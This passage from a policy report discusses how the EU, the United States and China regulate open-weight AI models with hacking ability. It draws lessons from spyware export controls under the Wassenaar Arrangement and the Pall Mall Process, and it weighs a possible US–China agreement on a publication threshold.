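Police action against criminal services has had useful but temporary effects. Uren describes an international campaign called Operation Endgame. In June 2026, it disrupted a network that spread malware through hijacked websites, taking down 106 servers and web addresses. Of the services the campaign had hit earlier, one returned within three months, another within about five and a third within six. Criminals still had to spend time rebuilding, and the security company Proofpoint found that some sellers became more careful about whom they sold to. A seller of AI hacking services could probably return faster, because they can download the same model again.

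### The law in the EU, the United States and China

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice that explains these duties lists offensive hacking among the risks to assess. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's technology department (DG CNECT), explains that developers who follow the code should also assign people to oversee, own, monitor and independently check their risks.

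Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this works only if the model is closed. In October, Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the act required the Hugging Face break-in to be reported but might not require the same for future incidents. The EU has also begun testing Chinese open-weight models as part of its response to AI-enabled attacks, according to *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026).

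No federal law stops an American company from publishing a model's weights. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. The White House showed companies the testing framework on 4 August, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Submission is voluntary. Open-weight models might come under review later if they make a breakthrough. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) described the range of models covered as unclear.

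The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because the government reviews models that a developer could withdraw after a mistake but not models with published weights, which nobody can withdraw.

State laws help only a little. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to protect weights against theft and tampering (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). That may keep criminals from getting a closed model, but it is irrelevant when a developer publishes its weights.

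Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher cited by The Next Web, says China's existing AI rules deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic hacking. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malware, and restrict exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. But Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports an exemption for technology that has already entered the public domain through open source or academic papers. The draft's effect on published models depends largely on whether publishing a new model counts as an export or as entering the public domain. If it counts as entering the public domain, a company could avoid the controls by publishing its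 model.

The Chinese draft would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Public comment closed on 15 November, after Moonshot's promised release date for the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What export rules and voluntary codes have achieved

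Governments have tried before to control the spread of hacking tools. About 40 states coordinate their export controls on weapons, and on technology with both civilian and military uses, through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013 they added systems for creating, delivering and controlling "intrusion software" to these controls, mainly because companies had sold spyware to repressive governments.

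The wording caused trouble for honest researchers. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, security companies objected that they might need a licence to send a foreign colleague details of a flaw. The government dropped the draft and renegotiated. In 2017 the members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, but the American rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. A delay that long for AI would exceed the time since ChatGPT's release.

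The controls gave governments some power over known sellers. In 2016, Italy withdrew the spyware company Hacking Team's general export licence. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Yet the number of countries that had bought spyware kept growing. Some sellers were in countries outside the agreement, and some governments inside it approved the sales.

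Wassenaar's lists also exempt software in the public domain. American export law has a similar exemption for published material, and the Biden administration's January 2025 controls on model weights left out published ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. An essay in Just Security explains that removing the exemption would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access without addressing misuse at home. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

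In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a voluntary effort to deal with the market in commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 states endorsed its code of practice, under which they should set rules for their own use of such tools, control exports and avoid buying from irresponsible companies. The code carries no penalties, and Israel, where NSO Group is based, was not among the first states to endorse it.

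It is too early to say whether the code has reduced abuse. It may help most through purchasing, because governments are the main customers for spyware and can refuse to buy it. Nobody has similar leverage over a company that gives its model away. A voluntary code for open weights would need the support of at least Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and would have to offer them something in return, such as early access to other companies' safety research or easier entry to foreign markets.

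### An agreement between the United States and China

The strongest open-weight models that AISI tested in 2026 all came from China, and the strongest closed ones came from the United States. The two governments could agree on a hacking test, a threshold above which their companies would not publish weights, and a minimum wait before publishing the weights of models below it. Both have reason to want this, since criminals can use a downloaded model to rob companies in either country.

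The US and China have taken some small steps. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The reported terms deal with accidents and war, and don't restrict what companies may publish.

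Compliance would be unusually easy to check because a published model, unlike a missile, can't be hidden. Evaluators can download it and run the agreed test. A leak would be harder to judge, because a government could secretly allow a release and then blame an employee or a thief.

Getting both sides to agree is the larger obstacle. Chinese companies win users around the world by publishing weights, so a threshold would hurt them more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which already keep their best models closed. The United States might have to offer something in return, such as access to chips, but it tightened the chip rules four days before Bessent described the military agreement. He has also said that sanctions over Chinese models are "on the table", according to Lawfare. A developer in a third country could eventually publish an equally capable model, but for now an agreement between the two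 governments could cover most of the few companies able to build one.
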